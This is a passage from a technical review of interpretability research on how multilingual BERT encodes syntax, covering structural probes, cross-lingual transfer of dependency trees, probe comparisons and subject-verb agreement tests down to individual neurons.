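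The selected heads were concentrated in layers 6 to 12. Most were selected for several languages, and a few for all nine. Two random sets of 20 heads out of 144 would have about three in common, and nine random sets would almost never share one, so the overlap is not due to chance. The contribution of the shared heads is less certain. The trees recovered more than half of the noun phrases in the languages tested for this, but a smaller share of the verb phrases, which tend to be longer.

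The study also compares mBERT with French and German single-language models. With the same version of the method, mBERT scored 45.6 in French and CamemBERT 42.8. In German, mBERT scored 40.3 and deepset's German BERT 39.7. CamemBERT's advantage when fine-tuned for parsing did not show up in its attention. That advantage may come from its vectors or from how well it adapts to the task, or this method may miss some of what its heads encode.

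### Changing the heads

These scores don't show that a model relies on its syntactic heads when it predicts a word. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested this in the English model GPT-2. In fragments such as *The woman by the window is*, they forced four subject–verb heads to attend only to *window*. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 means that the model treats *woman* as the subject and 0 means that it treats *window* as the subject. The model still favoured the real subject, so it must have had other sources of information about the subject. Forcing random heads to attend only to *window* had a weaker effect, but the difference was statistically significant on only one of two measures.

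In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) studied the newer multilingual models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They found that several languages often share nearly half of the heads that retrieve information from earlier text. These heads are not syntactic, but mBERT has a similar mixture of shared and language-specific heads.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) comes closer to syntax by replacing internal states during a translation from English into French with states from a translation into Dutch. French usually puts the noun before the adjective, and Dutch does the reverse. Replacing states at layer 14 of Llama 3 changed the model's most likely next word from *voiture* ("car") to *verte* ("green"), which is Dutch word order with French words. The model switched to Dutch words only with replacements from layer 17 onwards.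 In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, single heads could shift word order without much effect on the choice of language. In the smaller mGPT, the head with the most influence on word order seemed to affect the language as well.

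## A syntactic subspace shared by many languages

In most languages, no single attention head in mBERT recovers much more than half of the links in a dependency tree. But a model can also store syntax in its word vectors. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced a probe for recovering the whole tree from these vectors. The probe recovered trees from English BERT and from ELMo, an older recurrent network, but not from the baselines. Applying it to mBERT shows whether French and German trees lie in the same directions of the model's vector space or in separate ones.

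### The structural probe

The probe searches for a linear map under which distances between word vectors match distances in the tree. The tree distance d_T(i, j) is the number of links on the path between words i and j. The probe's distance is

d_B(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where hᵢ is the vector of word i in one layer, B is a matrix with k rows and 768 columns, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Training adjusts B to minimise

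Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ |d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)|

over a set of annotated sentences s. Dividing by the squared sentence length |s|² stops long sentences, which contain far more pairs of words, from dominating the total.

In a simplified example, the words in *the dog sleeps* have three-number vectors, with (0, 0, 5) for *the*, (1, 0, 2) for *dog* and (1, 1, 7) for *sleeps*. The squared distances are 10 for *the–dog*, 26 for *dog–sleeps* and 6 for *the–sleeps*, so the closest pair is *the–sleeps*, which the syntax tree does not link. A matrix B that keeps the first two numbers and drops the third moves the words to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The squared distances become 1, 1 and 2, which equal the tree distances, so the training error is zero. The predicted tree is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Here, the links are *the–dog* and *dog–sleeps*, for a UUAS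 of 100%.

The distances have to be squared because trees branch. In *the old dog sleeps*, the words *the*, *old* and *sleeps* are each one link from *dog* and two links from one another. With ordinary distances, *dog* would have to lie halfway between each pair of them, which is impossible for all three pairs. With squared distances, the three words can lie one unit from *dog* in perpendicular directions, and the squared distance between any two of them is 2 by Pythagoras' theorem. The same construction works for any tree if every link has its own perpendicular direction, so a sentence of n words needs n − 1 dimensions for a perfect fit.

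### Probing one language with another language's trees

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained a structural probe on mBERT's vectors for each of 11 languages and tested it on the others. They also trained probes on all the languages except the test language, and one probe on all 11. mBERT stayed the same throughout and had already been trained on Wikipedia text in every language, so in the transfer tests only the probe had not been trained on the test language.

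One baseline links each word to the next. The other is a probe trained on a copy of mBERT whose layers have random weights. The copy keeps mBERT's trained token and position vectors, although Chi and colleagues describe it as untrained. The table gives UUAS for six of the languages and the average for all 11.

| Test language | Chain | Random layers | Same language | Best other language | All other languages | All together |
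|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 46.4 | 61.2 | 81.3 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| German | 42.8 | 55.2 | 83.4 | 70.8 | 75.1 | 79.6 |
| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 75.9 |
| Spanish | 44.6 | 55.3 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 72.0 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 66.3 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 57.8 |
| Average of 11 | 47.9 | 52.9 | 76.8 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 74.1 |

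A probe trained on the test language beat the stronger baseline by 22 points on average. A probe trained only on the other ten languages achieved about 70% of that gain. Much of the information the French probe uses, for example, must therefore lie in a subspace that the probes for other languages also use. The score from training on the best single other language is slightly inflated because Chi and colleagues picked that language after seeing the results, but the probe trained on all ten others required no such choice.

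The languages only partly share this subspace. The probe trained on all 11 languages scored 2.7 points lower on average than separate probes for each language, and 8.5 points lower in Chinese. It would have done as well as the separate probes if every language used exactly the same directions. In Chinese, a probe trained on other languages scored only about seven points above the chain baseline.

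Trees were easiest to recover from layers 7 and 8 in all the languages. Giving B more than about 64 to 128 rows did not improve the results further, so the probe needs only a small part of mBERT's 768 dimensions. Such a limit is likely for geometric reasons, since even a 50-word sentence needs only 49 dimensions for a perfect fit. Chi and colleagues say their results closely match those of Hewitt and Manning for an English BERT of the same size, although the two studies used different treebanks.

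UUAS also exaggerates the differences between languages. The five languages that Chi and colleagues class as Western European (Czech, English, French, German and Spanish) scored 9.3 points higher than the rest. The gap was small when they instead measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances for all pairs of words. A perfect UUAS only requires linked words to be closer together than unlinked ones, whereas the correlation also depends on the order of the longer distances.

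### Subspace angles and French adjectives

The rows of B span the subspace of directions that the probe reads. Chi and colleagues compared the subspaces of different languages by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used. An average of 0° means that the subspaces coincide, and 90° means that they are perpendicular.

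For each test language, they ranked the other languages by the angle between their probes' subspaces and by how well their probes transferred. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.78 for UUAS. This is partly inevitable, because two probes that rely on nearly the same directions tend to make similar predictions. Still, the correlation supports the interpretation that transfer depends on overlapping subspaces.

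A probe could score well on average but still fail on constructions that its training language lacks. In French, some adjectives come before the noun and others after it, whereas German adjectives come before the noun and Indonesian ones usually come after. Chi and colleagues therefore trained probes on languages with one dominant order and tested them only on the links between French nouns and adjectives.

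The order of adjectives and nouns in a probe's training language made almost no difference to how well it recovered the links between them. The German probe recovered 93% of the links for adjectives before the noun and 90% for those after it, an order that never occurred in its training data. Probes trained on the six languages that put adjectives first averaged 84% and 86%, and those trained on the three languages that put them last averaged 87% and 88%.

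However, adjectives usually stand right next to their nouns, so a probe could find most of these links by joining neighbouring words. The comparison includes no score for random layers on these links, which would have shown how much nearness alone explains. Chi and colleagues state that 69.8% of the French adjectives came before the noun. That is surprisingly high for French and may be the share that came after the noun, but this error would not change the comparison.

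### Clusters that resemble grammatical relations

A structural probe learns from unlabelled trees. It receives the information that *dog* and *sleeps* are one link apart, but not that *dog* is the subject. Chi and colleagues used this to look for relations that the probe had no reason to memorise. For each link, they computed the vector

v = B(h_head − h_dependent)

Training pushes the length of v towards 1 for every link, whatever the relation, but does not constrain its direction. If v points one way for subjects in French and English and another way for objects, that difference must come from mBERT's vectors.

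They computed 100,000 such vectors and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep nearby points together. The points formed clusters that mostly matched UD relations, and links with the same label from different languages usually fell in the same cluster. With random layers, many clusters instead contained a single word, such as English *for* or French *pour*, and equivalent relations in the two languages barely overlapped.

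Some clusters were finer than UD's categories. UD has one relation for determiners, but definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives formed separate groups. Negative words such as *not* stood apart from other adverbial modifiers. Other clusters followed word order more than grammar. Adjectives before the noun and adjectives after it formed two groups, and definite articles at the start of a sentence were separate from other definite articles. Phrases like *in the garden* (as in *she slept in the garden*) fell near the subjects if they came early in the sentence and near the objects otherwise.

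The evidence here is weaker than in the transfer experiments because Chi and colleagues judged the agreement with UD by eye. A count of how often points in the same cluster share a UD label would have been more informative. t-SNE can create clusters or alter the gaps between them, so they repeated it with several settings. When they drew the plot with principal component analysis instead, which keeps the two directions of greatest spread, no clear pattern appeared. In a more reassuring check, they replaced the probe with principal component analysis and kept t-SNE for the drawing. The major groups were still visible, so they do not depend entirely on the probe.

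### Are these relations universal?

Chi and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that mBERT "induces universal grammatical relations without any explicit supervision". Seven of the 11 languages are Indo-European, and they acknowledge that the sample does not represent the world's languages. The weak transfer to Chinese also suggests that a broader sample would lower the average.

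UD may account for some of the sharing. Its designers link content words directly, partly so that trees in different languages look alike. A probe trained on German UD trees therefore has a good chance of fitting French ones, even if another equally reasonable analysis would show larger differences between the two languages. Repeating the transfer experiment with SUD, a version of UD that makes function words the parents, would show how much of the sharing depends on the annotation.

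Shared subword tokens may also explain transfer between languages, because related languages have many tokens in common. Chi and colleagues could not rule this out for every pair of languages, but they found some transfer between languages that share very few tokens. It also takes a causal test, rather than a probe, to show whether mBERT uses the shared subspace to predict words.

The result is still notable because mBERT's training did not require French and Arabic to use similar directions for syntax. Representing each language's syntax separately would have been a reasonable way to avoid interference. The transfer results are evidence against complete separation, at least for the languages tested.

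### Rotating one language onto another

The partial sharing could have two causes. Languages might store syntax in the same way but in different directions, or they might organise it differently altogether. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, tried to separate the two possibilities by splitting the probe's matrix into a rotation and a scaling. Their distance is

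d(i, j) = ‖s ⊙ Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where V is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any lengths, s is a list of scaling factors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The rotation lines up the syntactic directions with the axes. The scaling then stretches the useful axes and shrinks the others. This form can express any distance that the original probe can.

They trained the probe on layer 7 of mBERT for nine languages in three ways. The languages had separate rotations and scalings in the first, shared only the scaling in the second, and shared both in the third. The rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances averaged 0.828 when the languages shared neither. Sharing only the scaling left the average unchanged, and sharing both lowered it by 0.015.

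The loss from sharing everything was zero in English and Finnish and 0.006 in French, but 0.027 in Arabic, 0.032 in Basque and 0.039 in Chinese. It depended strongly on how much a language differs from English in the *World Atlas of Language Structures* (WALS), a database of grammatical features, and less on the size of the language's Wikipedia. The model apparently stores tree distances in much the same directions for English, French and Finnish, but in somewhat different ones for Chinese and Basque.

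Limisiewicz and Mareček take the success of the separate rotations as a sign that the representations have the same shape in all nine languages. But each rotation can select any directions in the space, so the languages only have to share the scaling factors. Two completely separate grammars would pass this test if they used a similar number of directions with similar strength. The small loss with a shared rotation is better evidence of a common subspace.

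They also built directed parse trees from these probes. With no Chinese sentences in training, the fully shared probe attached 52.9% of Chinese words to the correct parent. After training on 1,000 Chinese sentences, it reached only 57.2%, while a probe with a separate Chinese rotation reached 60.6%. In general, learning a useful rotation took between 100 and 1,000 annotated sentences.

### Syntactic difference and transfer between languages

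The overlap between languages may also explain why a parser trained on one language works better in some languages than in others. Xu, Gui and colleagues (2022) examined this in 24 languages in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT*. They represented each link between a head and its dependent by the difference h_head − h_dependent at layer 7, without a trained map. The links in each language's treebank form a cloud of points labelled with UD relations. Xu and colleagues compared languages by the optimal transport distance between their clouds, which measures the least change needed to turn one cloud into the other.

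They checked this measure against linguists' comparison of languages, which was based on yes-or-no grammatical parameters. The correlation was 0.80, but it was already 0.72 with mBERT's input vectors, which contain no context, and 0.68 with random layers. Most of the agreement therefore does not require anything the layers learned. The labels alone could produce some of it, because languages with different grammars also use the UD relations in different proportions.

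The link with transfer is more convincing. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT as a parser on one language and measured how far its labelled score fell in another. This drop correlated strongly with the syntactic difference between the two languages in the original mBERT. The correlation was only 0.51 when the difference was measured in the input vectors and 0.45 when it was measured in random layers. But Xu and colleagues overstate this evidence when they say the syntactic difference plays a "crucial role" in transfer. Languages with similar grammars also tend to share vocabulary, and the experiment did not vary the syntactic difference alone.

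Fine-tuning changed the distances unevenly. After fine-tuning on English, links with the same relation in English and Spanish moved much closer together than links with different relations. But fine-tuning on Polish distorted the relationships among other languages, and distances from English no longer correlated significantly with the original ones.

Xu and colleagues also predicted the differences in mBERT from 116 WALS features. Their regression explained 85% of the variation, and word-order features mattered most. The same languages presumably appeared in both the training and the test pairs, which would make prediction easier, so Xu and colleagues also tried to choose the best training language for five new languages. In this small test, where 100 is a perfect ranking of the top choices, the regression scored 77.0, a modest gain over the 71.7 for an existing measure of syntactic distance.

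### UD against surface-syntactic trees

All these studies took UD trees as the correct answer. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, by Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, compared UD with SUD in 13 languages. Its "BERT" is mBERT, one model for all 13 languages, whereas each of its ELMo models covers a single language.

Kulmizev and colleagues needed directed trees, so they added a second probe from Hewitt and Manning, which predicts how many links separate a word from the root. If two words are close together, the one nearer the root becomes the parent. They therefore scored the trees with UAS, which is stricter than the undirected UUAS.

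With mBERT, UD trees scored about 3 points higher than SUD trees at layer 7 and 4 points higher with a weighted mix of all the layers. In Italian and Japanese, the advantage was 10 points or more in the best layers. UD trees also scored higher with the ELMo models, so the advantage does not depend on multilingual training. ELMo's scores were lower throughout, peaking at 65, while mBERT reached 79 in some languages. This gap does not isolate the effect of multilingual training, because the ELMo models were also smaller, had a different design and were trained on much less text.

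Kulmizev and colleagues then looked for the cause of the preference, and found that tree height explained it better than treebank size or general parsing difficulty. SUD places function words between content words, so the longest path from the root averages 5.9 links, compared with 4.2 in UD. Languages whose trees gained more height under SUD showed a larger advantage for UD, with a correlation of 0.82. Cutting every treebank to 3,664 sentences made little difference, and fully trained parsers did about equally well on both formats, attaching 89.9% of words correctly under UD and 89.6% under SUD.

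This result may mean that mBERT's vectors represent links between content words more directly, or only that structural probes are worse at fitting tall trees. If the second explanation is right, the preference comes from the probe and reveals little about mBERT. Languages such as Basque, Finnish and Turkish cannot help decide between the two, because they use few prepositions and both schemes give them trees of similar height.

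### Single-language models under the same probe

In *Sort by Structure*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) directly compared mBERT with single-language BERT models. Training a full parser on every available model takes a lot of compute, so they tested whether a probe that needs much less could predict which model would make the best parser. The probe, DepProbe, produces labelled, directed trees by combining a structural probe with a second linear map that predicts each word's relation to its parent.

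For each of nine treebanks, they tested three multilingual models and one to three single-language models, for a total of 46 combinations of model and language. The table compares mBERT with the single-language model that had the best probe score. All figures are labelled attachment scores (LAS).

| Language | mBERT, probe | Single-language, probe | mBERT, full parser | Single-language, full parser |
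|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 54.8 | 59.0 | 83.5 | 85.8 |
| Chinese | 49.1 | 47.7 | 84.6 | 85.9 |
| English | 64.5 | 63.4 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Finnish | 54.5 | 68.9 | 89.1 | 93.4 |
| Ancient Greek | 41.6 | 60.0 | 73.1 | 87.3 |
| Hebrew | 60.2 | 61.4 | 86.7 | 89.6 |
| Korean | 46.6 | 51.0 | 83.8 | 86.8 |
| Russian | 60.7 | 63.2 | 89.1 | 90.3 |
| Swedish | 55.5 | 61.7 | 87.5 | 90.8 |

The single-language models made better parsers in all nine languages, but mBERT scored higher with the probe in English and Chinese. The largest gaps were in Ancient Greek and Finnish. The Finnish gap may partly reflect the differences in tokenizer and training text that Rust and colleagues examined, so these results do not isolate the effect of the number of languages either. The Russian model in the table also has 24 layers, twice as many as mBERT. A 12-layer Russian RoBERTa scored only 15.6 with the probe,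 so training on one language does not guarantee that syntax is accessible.

The probe correctly predicted which of two models would make the better parser 79% of the time. Most of its errors involved RemBERT, a 32-layer multilingual model. The probe recovered very little from RemBERT, with scores as low as 5.2 in Chinese, yet RemBERT was the best parser in four of the nine languages after fine-tuning. Without RemBERT, the probe was right 89% of the time.

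RemBERT might store syntax in a form that a linear probe cannot read. To test this, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained a larger, non-linear parser on the frozen vectors, but RemBERT still scored below mBERT in eight of the nine languages. They suspect the cause is RemBERT's separate input and output token vectors, which the other models lack, but RemBERT also differs in size and depth. The results show that a model can be an excellent starting point for a parser even when little syntax can be recovered from it before fine-tuning.

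### Word meaning and nonsense sentences

Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell objected in 2021 that probes may use meaning, so a high score may not measure syntax alone. In *the dog near the house barks*, for example, a probe could link *dog* to *barks* because dogs bark and houses do not. The control tasks described earlier do not address this objection, since they measure memorisation.

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, tested the objection with grammatical but nonsensical sentences in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in UD treebanks with other words that occur with the same part of speech, the same relation to their parent and the same kinds of dependents. They then adjusted the inflection of each replacement and applied rules for each language, such as changing *an* to *a*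 before a consonant. The original tree remains correct for the new sentence, but the content words no longer make sense together.

Arps and colleagues trained DepProbe on ordinary sentences and tested it on both versions. With mBERT, the labelled score fell from 70.4 to 66.1 in French, from 80.2 to 76.2 in German, from 67.9 to 63.8 in English and from 69.2 to 66.1 in Russian. The drop in Arabic was larger, from 55.5 to 47.2. Accuracy fell more for finding the right parent than for naming the relation. The English single-language model RoBERTa lost 4.0 points, almost the same as mBERT's loss in English, so there is no sign that multilingual training makes a probe more dependent on meaning.

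In all five languages, the labelled score fell further with the multilingual text generator mGPT than with mBERT. The difference ranged from 2.4 points in English and French to 5.2 in Arabic. mGPT computes each word's vector from the words before it, so a parent that comes later cannot affect it. Word meaning may therefore be a more useful clue to what follows.

Some of the loss may come from grammatical errors in the nonsense sentences rather than their lack of meaning. Native speakers judged 87% of a small sample of the French sentences grammatical, but only 73% of the German ones. The replacements also preserved some information about individual words. Verbs that take an object were replaced with other verbs that do, so a probe can still benefit from knowing which verbs take objects. The experiment rules out plausible combinations of words as the main source of the scores, but it doesn't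 rule out knowledge of how each word is used grammatically.

### Three scores for French

By the three methods covered so far, mBERT's score for French dependency trees is 41, 48.3 or 81.3.

| Method | Score | Measure | Baseline | Use of correct trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 41 | UUAS | 40 (neighbours) | Choosing one of 144 heads |
| Head ensembles | 48.3 | UAS | 34.7 (chain) | Choosing up to four heads per relation and direction; the true root |
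| Structural probe | 81.3 | UUAS | 61.2 (random layers) | Training a matrix |

Ravishankar et al. and Limisiewicz et al. extracted their trees from attention weights, whereas Chi et al. used word vectors. The ensemble score also counts a link only if its direction is correct, so it would be the same or higher on the undirected measure. However, the ensemble method was given the true root of every sentence. The test sentences probably differed too, because the French PUD treebank has only 1,000 sentences, a small number for training a probe.

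The methods differ most in how much they learn from annotated trees. A probe with 128 rows has 98,304 trainable parameters, while the other two methods only select from existing heads. Even with random layers, the probe reached 61.2 in French, 20 points above the best attention head. Roughly half of the 40-point gap between the lowest and highest scores can therefore come from the probe's training and the token vectors, without any contribution from what mBERT's layers learned.

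The other half does depend on those layers. mBERT's vectors contain far more of the French tree than any one head reveals, and French ranks third among the probe's 11 languages, behind Czech and German. The head's one-point lead over the neighbour rule was a poor measure of how well mBERT represents French syntax.

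## Subject–verb agreement in predictions and in neurons

A structural probe can recover most of a French dependency tree from mBERT's vectors. Researchers can use subject–verb agreement to test whether mBERT also uses such information to predict a word.

### Sentences with a distracting noun

In *The farmer near the parents smiles*, the noun nearest the verb would take *smile*, so a model has to find the subject to fill in the masked verb correctly. The same is true of the German sentence *Der Lehrer neben den Ministern lacht* ("the teacher next to the ministers laughs"), where *lachen* would be wrong. The model has an extra clue in German, because *den Ministern* is dative and so cannot be the subject.

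Both sentences come from CLAMS (Cross-Linguistic Assessment of Models on Syntax), which Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*. CLAMS covers seven constructions in English, French, German, Hebrew and Russian. Speakers with training in linguistics wrote small grammars that combine words from fixed lists, so a model is unlikely to have seen the sentences before. The table shows the tested verb in bold and mBERT's accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50%.

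| Construction | Example | English | French | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The author **laughs** | 100 | 100 | 95 | 70 | 65 |
| Short coordination | The senator smiles and **laughs** | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 80 |
| Long coordination | The manager writes in a journal every day and **likes** to watch television shows | 92 | 98 | 100 | 73 | – |
| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater **smile** | 88 | 57 | 73 | 61 | 70 |
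| Within an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents **love** swims | 83 | – | – | – | – |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love **swims** | 87 | 86 | 93 | 55 | 67 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents **smiles** | 92 | 57 | 95 | 62 | 56 |

mBERT did well in English and mostly well in German. In French, it was close to guessing on two constructions but scored 86% across object relative clauses, which are usually harder. In both of the weak French constructions, the distracting noun stands directly before the gap. In an object relative clause, the distracting noun already has a verb of its own, such as *love* in the English example. mBERT may therefore have matched some French verbs to the nearest noun that still lacked one. English word order is the same in these constructions, however, and mBERT had no such trouble there.

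The French scores also rest on few verbs, so one or two unusual verbs could shift a score considerably. Mueller and colleagues dropped pairs in which a verb form was missing from mBERT's vocabulary, which left 40 French and 20 Hebrew pairs for simple agreement. Outside English, no verbs remained for agreement within an object relative clause.

mBERT made many mistakes in Hebrew and Russian even when the verb directly followed its subject. Small recurrent networks, each trained on a single language, scored 95% in Hebrew and 91% in Russian on simple agreement, so the languages themselves do not explain the errors. Mueller and colleagues suspect that mBERT's shared vocabulary and mostly Latin-script training text put these two languages at a disadvantage.

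### Is a single-language model better at agreement?

Mueller and colleagues also compared mBERT with the English BERT on a larger set of English constructions. Over ten types of subject–verb agreement, English BERT averaged 89% and mBERT 87%. mBERT's lower average comes entirely from two constructions in which English omits the word *that*, as in *the farmer the parents love swims*. mBERT scored 61% and 64% on these, against 79% and 86% for English BERT. None of the other CLAMS languages allows this omission, so mBERT's training on other languages may have been unhelpful here. On the other eight constructions, mBERT averaged 93% and English BERT 90%. mBERT was also weaker at choosing between *himself* and *themselves*, scoring 83% against 88%.

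The English BERT scores came from an earlier study and covered more verbs than the mBERT scores, because English BERT's vocabulary contains more English verbs as whole entries. For agreement within an object relative clause, English BERT's score is based on 15,960 pairs and mBERT's on 5,320. The verbs in mBERT's vocabulary are presumably the more common ones, which could have made its test easier.

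A second comparison in the same study controls the training text much better than any comparison between published BERT models. Mueller and colleagues trained separate LSTMs, recurrent networks that process text from left to right, on 80 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of five languages, then trained a multilingual LSTM on all five collections together. The multilingual LSTM's average accuracy was lower than the monolingual LSTMs' in every language, by 3 points in English, 5 in French, 7 in Hebrew and 9 in German and Russian. The languages seem to have interfered with one another. However, the multilingual network was no larger than the monolingual ones and used settings chosen for a single language, so a larger one might have lost less accuracy.

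Capitalising the first word of each sentence raised the English LSTM's accuracy on agreement across subject relative clauses by 24 points, and the French LSTM's accuracy on agreement across prepositional phrases by 20. A low score on generated sentences can therefore have causes largely unrelated to grammar.

Zaczynska, Feldhus and colleagues (2020) tested the German DBMDZ model, a base-size model that they call "GBERT large", in *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests*. They wrote 14 tests with 13,002 sentences in total. The model scored 90% on agreement across prepositional phrases, 92% across object relative clauses and 99% across subject relative clauses. It scored only 59% to 75% on coordinated verbs, as in *Der Autor redet mit Menschen und lacht* ("the author talks to people and laughs"). mBERT had scored 97% and 100% on the coordinations in CLAMS.

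The two studies scored the models differently, so their results don't show that mBERT is better at German coordination. Zaczynska and colleagues left the verb visible and compared the model's average loss on the two complete sentences. Their method can include verbs that the tokenizer splits, as long as both forms have the same number of pieces. But a model that can see *lachen* can give it a high probability just by copying it. Zaczynska and colleagues argue that copying does no harm because it affects both sentences, but this is true only if both forms are equally easy to copy. In long coordinations, all of the model's errors involved plural subjects, which may reflect a preference for one verb form more than a failure to find the subject.

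One of the German tests puts the object first, as in *Diese Romane empfahl der Autor* ("the author recommended these novels"). A model that matches the verb to the first noun will wrongly prefer the plural *empfahlen*. The DBMDZ model was right 80% of the time, but did worse when the two nouns differed in number. It therefore doesn't rely on noun order alone, though the order probably influences it.

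The Dutch test with *die* and *dat* involves a different kind of agreement, but it compares single-language models with mBERT on the same task. Delobelle and colleagues report 98.03% accuracy for the first version of RobBERT and 98.75% for the second, against 90.21% for mBERT, which made almost eight times as many errors as the second version. Missing vocabulary entries cannot explain the gap, since both candidates are short, common words. RobBERT might do better because it was trained on far more Dutch text, or mBERT could be confusing Dutch *die* with the German article *die*, but the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

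### Agreement in natural text

In *Does BERT agree?*, Bacon and Regier (2019) tested agreement on real sentences from UD treebanks. They used English BERT for English and mBERT for 25 other languages, so no language has a score from both models. They covered agreement between subjects and verbs, nouns and determiners, nouns and adjectives next to them, and subjects and adjectives after a verb, as in French *les clés sont cassées* ("the keys are broken").

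They masked the noun or pronoun instead of the word that agrees with it. They then looked up every noun or pronoun in the model's vocabulary whose grammatical features were known, about 1,468 words for a typical example. The model passed if words with the right features had a higher average probability than words with the wrong ones. This prevents a single common verb form from deciding the result. But BERT usually concentrates its probability on a few words, so the average mostly reflects its top guesses.

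The models were right in 94.3% of almost a million examples. They scored above 90% in most languages and below 60% in none. Accuracy fell slightly as the distance between the agreeing words grew and as more distracting nouns appeared.

The task was easier than CLAMS, however. About 71% of the examples involved determiners or adjectives inside a noun phrase, where the agreeing words are usually close together. Other words could also reveal the answer, as Bacon and Regier acknowledge. When the model had to predict *clés* in *les clés cassées*, both *les* and *cassées* showed that it was plural. Their result shows that mBERT's predictions usually fit the grammar of the sentence, but it is weaker evidence about whether mBERT can find a distant subject.

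*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a newer benchmark, combines natural sentences with minimal pairs. It contains 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, drawn from UD treebanks, and tests agreement in number, person and gender. Subject–verb agreement in number is available for 90 of the languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the benchmark fairly simple and reports that the Goldfish models, which have 125 million parameters and are about the size of BERT-base, average 95.8% across the European languages. Scores this high from models of that size leave little room to distinguish good models in these languages. CLAMS has also remained in use, for instance as one of the six benchmarks on which *RuBLiMP* (2024) evaluates 17 multilingual models.

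### Changing one neuron at a time

Models with the same accuracy can compute agreement differently. An accurate multilingual model might, for example, compute it separately for each language. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) looked for the individual neurons responsible for agreement. A neuron here is one of the 768 numbers in a word's vector at the input or at one of mBERT's 12 layers, which makes 9,984 neurons in total.

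The method, causal mediation analysis, swaps values between a singular and a plural prompt one neuron at a time. For a prompt with a singular subject, it starts from the ratio

y = p(plural verb) / p(singular verb)

Suppose that in *The dog near the houses ___*, the model gives *bark* a probability of 2% and *barks* 10%. Then y is 0.2. If giving one neuron its value from the same prompt with *dogs* raises *bark* to 3% and leaves *barks* at 10%, y becomes 0.3. The neuron's effect is the relative change,

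effect = y after / y before − 1

which is 0.5 in the example. Averaged over many sentences, a positive effect means that the neuron carries information about number that pushes the model towards the right verb. Edmiston's attention scores could not show this, because they measured only where the heads attended.

Mueller, Xia and Linzen translated sentences from an earlier English study into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They tested mBERT, single-language BERT-type models including CamemBERT and BERTje, and XGLM, a multilingual text generator. They left out XLM-R because its tokenizer split too many of the nouns and verbs.

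In every model, effects followed one pattern across the layers when the verb came right after its subject and a different pattern when other words separated them. mBERT's patterns were similar in all the languages, even Finnish, which is unrelated to the others. The single-language models differed more from one another. Multilingual training may have caused mBERT's uniformity, but any two separately trained models can differ, as CamemBERT and FlauBERT do.

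Similar curves can come from different neurons, so Mueller, Xia and Linzen listed the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each construction and language. In English, mBERT's lists for different constructions shared significantly more neurons than expected by chance. These lists shared almost no neurons with those for common word pairs or plausible combinations such as *red apple*, so the neurons seem to respond to agreement and not just to familiar phrases. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) makes a related claim about large language models in its title.

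XGLM's English and French neuron lists overlapped significantly for every pair of constructions, though less than its lists within one language. In mBERT, the overlap between languages was significant only between sentences with a prepositional phrase and other sentences with words between the subject and the verb. Mueller, Xia and Linzen concluded that masked language models rarely share agreement neurons across languages. They suggested that processing text from left to right may encourage more sharing, but XGLM also has twice as many layers as mBERT and different training data.

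They then changed the strongest neurons together, adding about 1% of the network at a time, to see how many it took to reach the largest effect. For simple agreement in French, it took 29.8% of the network in mBERT and 10.6% in CamemBERT. In Dutch, it took 2.9% in mBERT and 5.8% in BERTje. Neither multilingual nor single-language models consistently needed a larger share.

In mBERT, the largest effect for simple agreement was about 340, but changing all the neurons at once had an effect close to zero. Mueller, Xia and Linzen infer that many neurons weakly oppose the correct verb and cancel out the few that strongly support it, so prediction tests may underestimate how sensitive mBERT is to syntax. The small total effect is compatible with mBERT's perfect English score on simple agreement, because accuracy doesn't measure the size of a preference. If y rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the model gets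 both sentences right with a total effect of only 0.22. The 340 figure needs more caution, because it comes from a network that mixes neuron values from a singular and a plural sentence.

### Neurons that detect agreement errors

De Varda and Marelli (2023) reached a different conclusion about masked models in *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax*. They took the simple agreement and long coordination sentences from CLAMS in all five languages and ran the complete grammatical and ungrammatical versions through mBERT and XLM-R. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from the verb's vector whether the sentence was grammatical. They ranked a layer's 768 neurons by the size of their classifier weights and compared the top 100 across languages.

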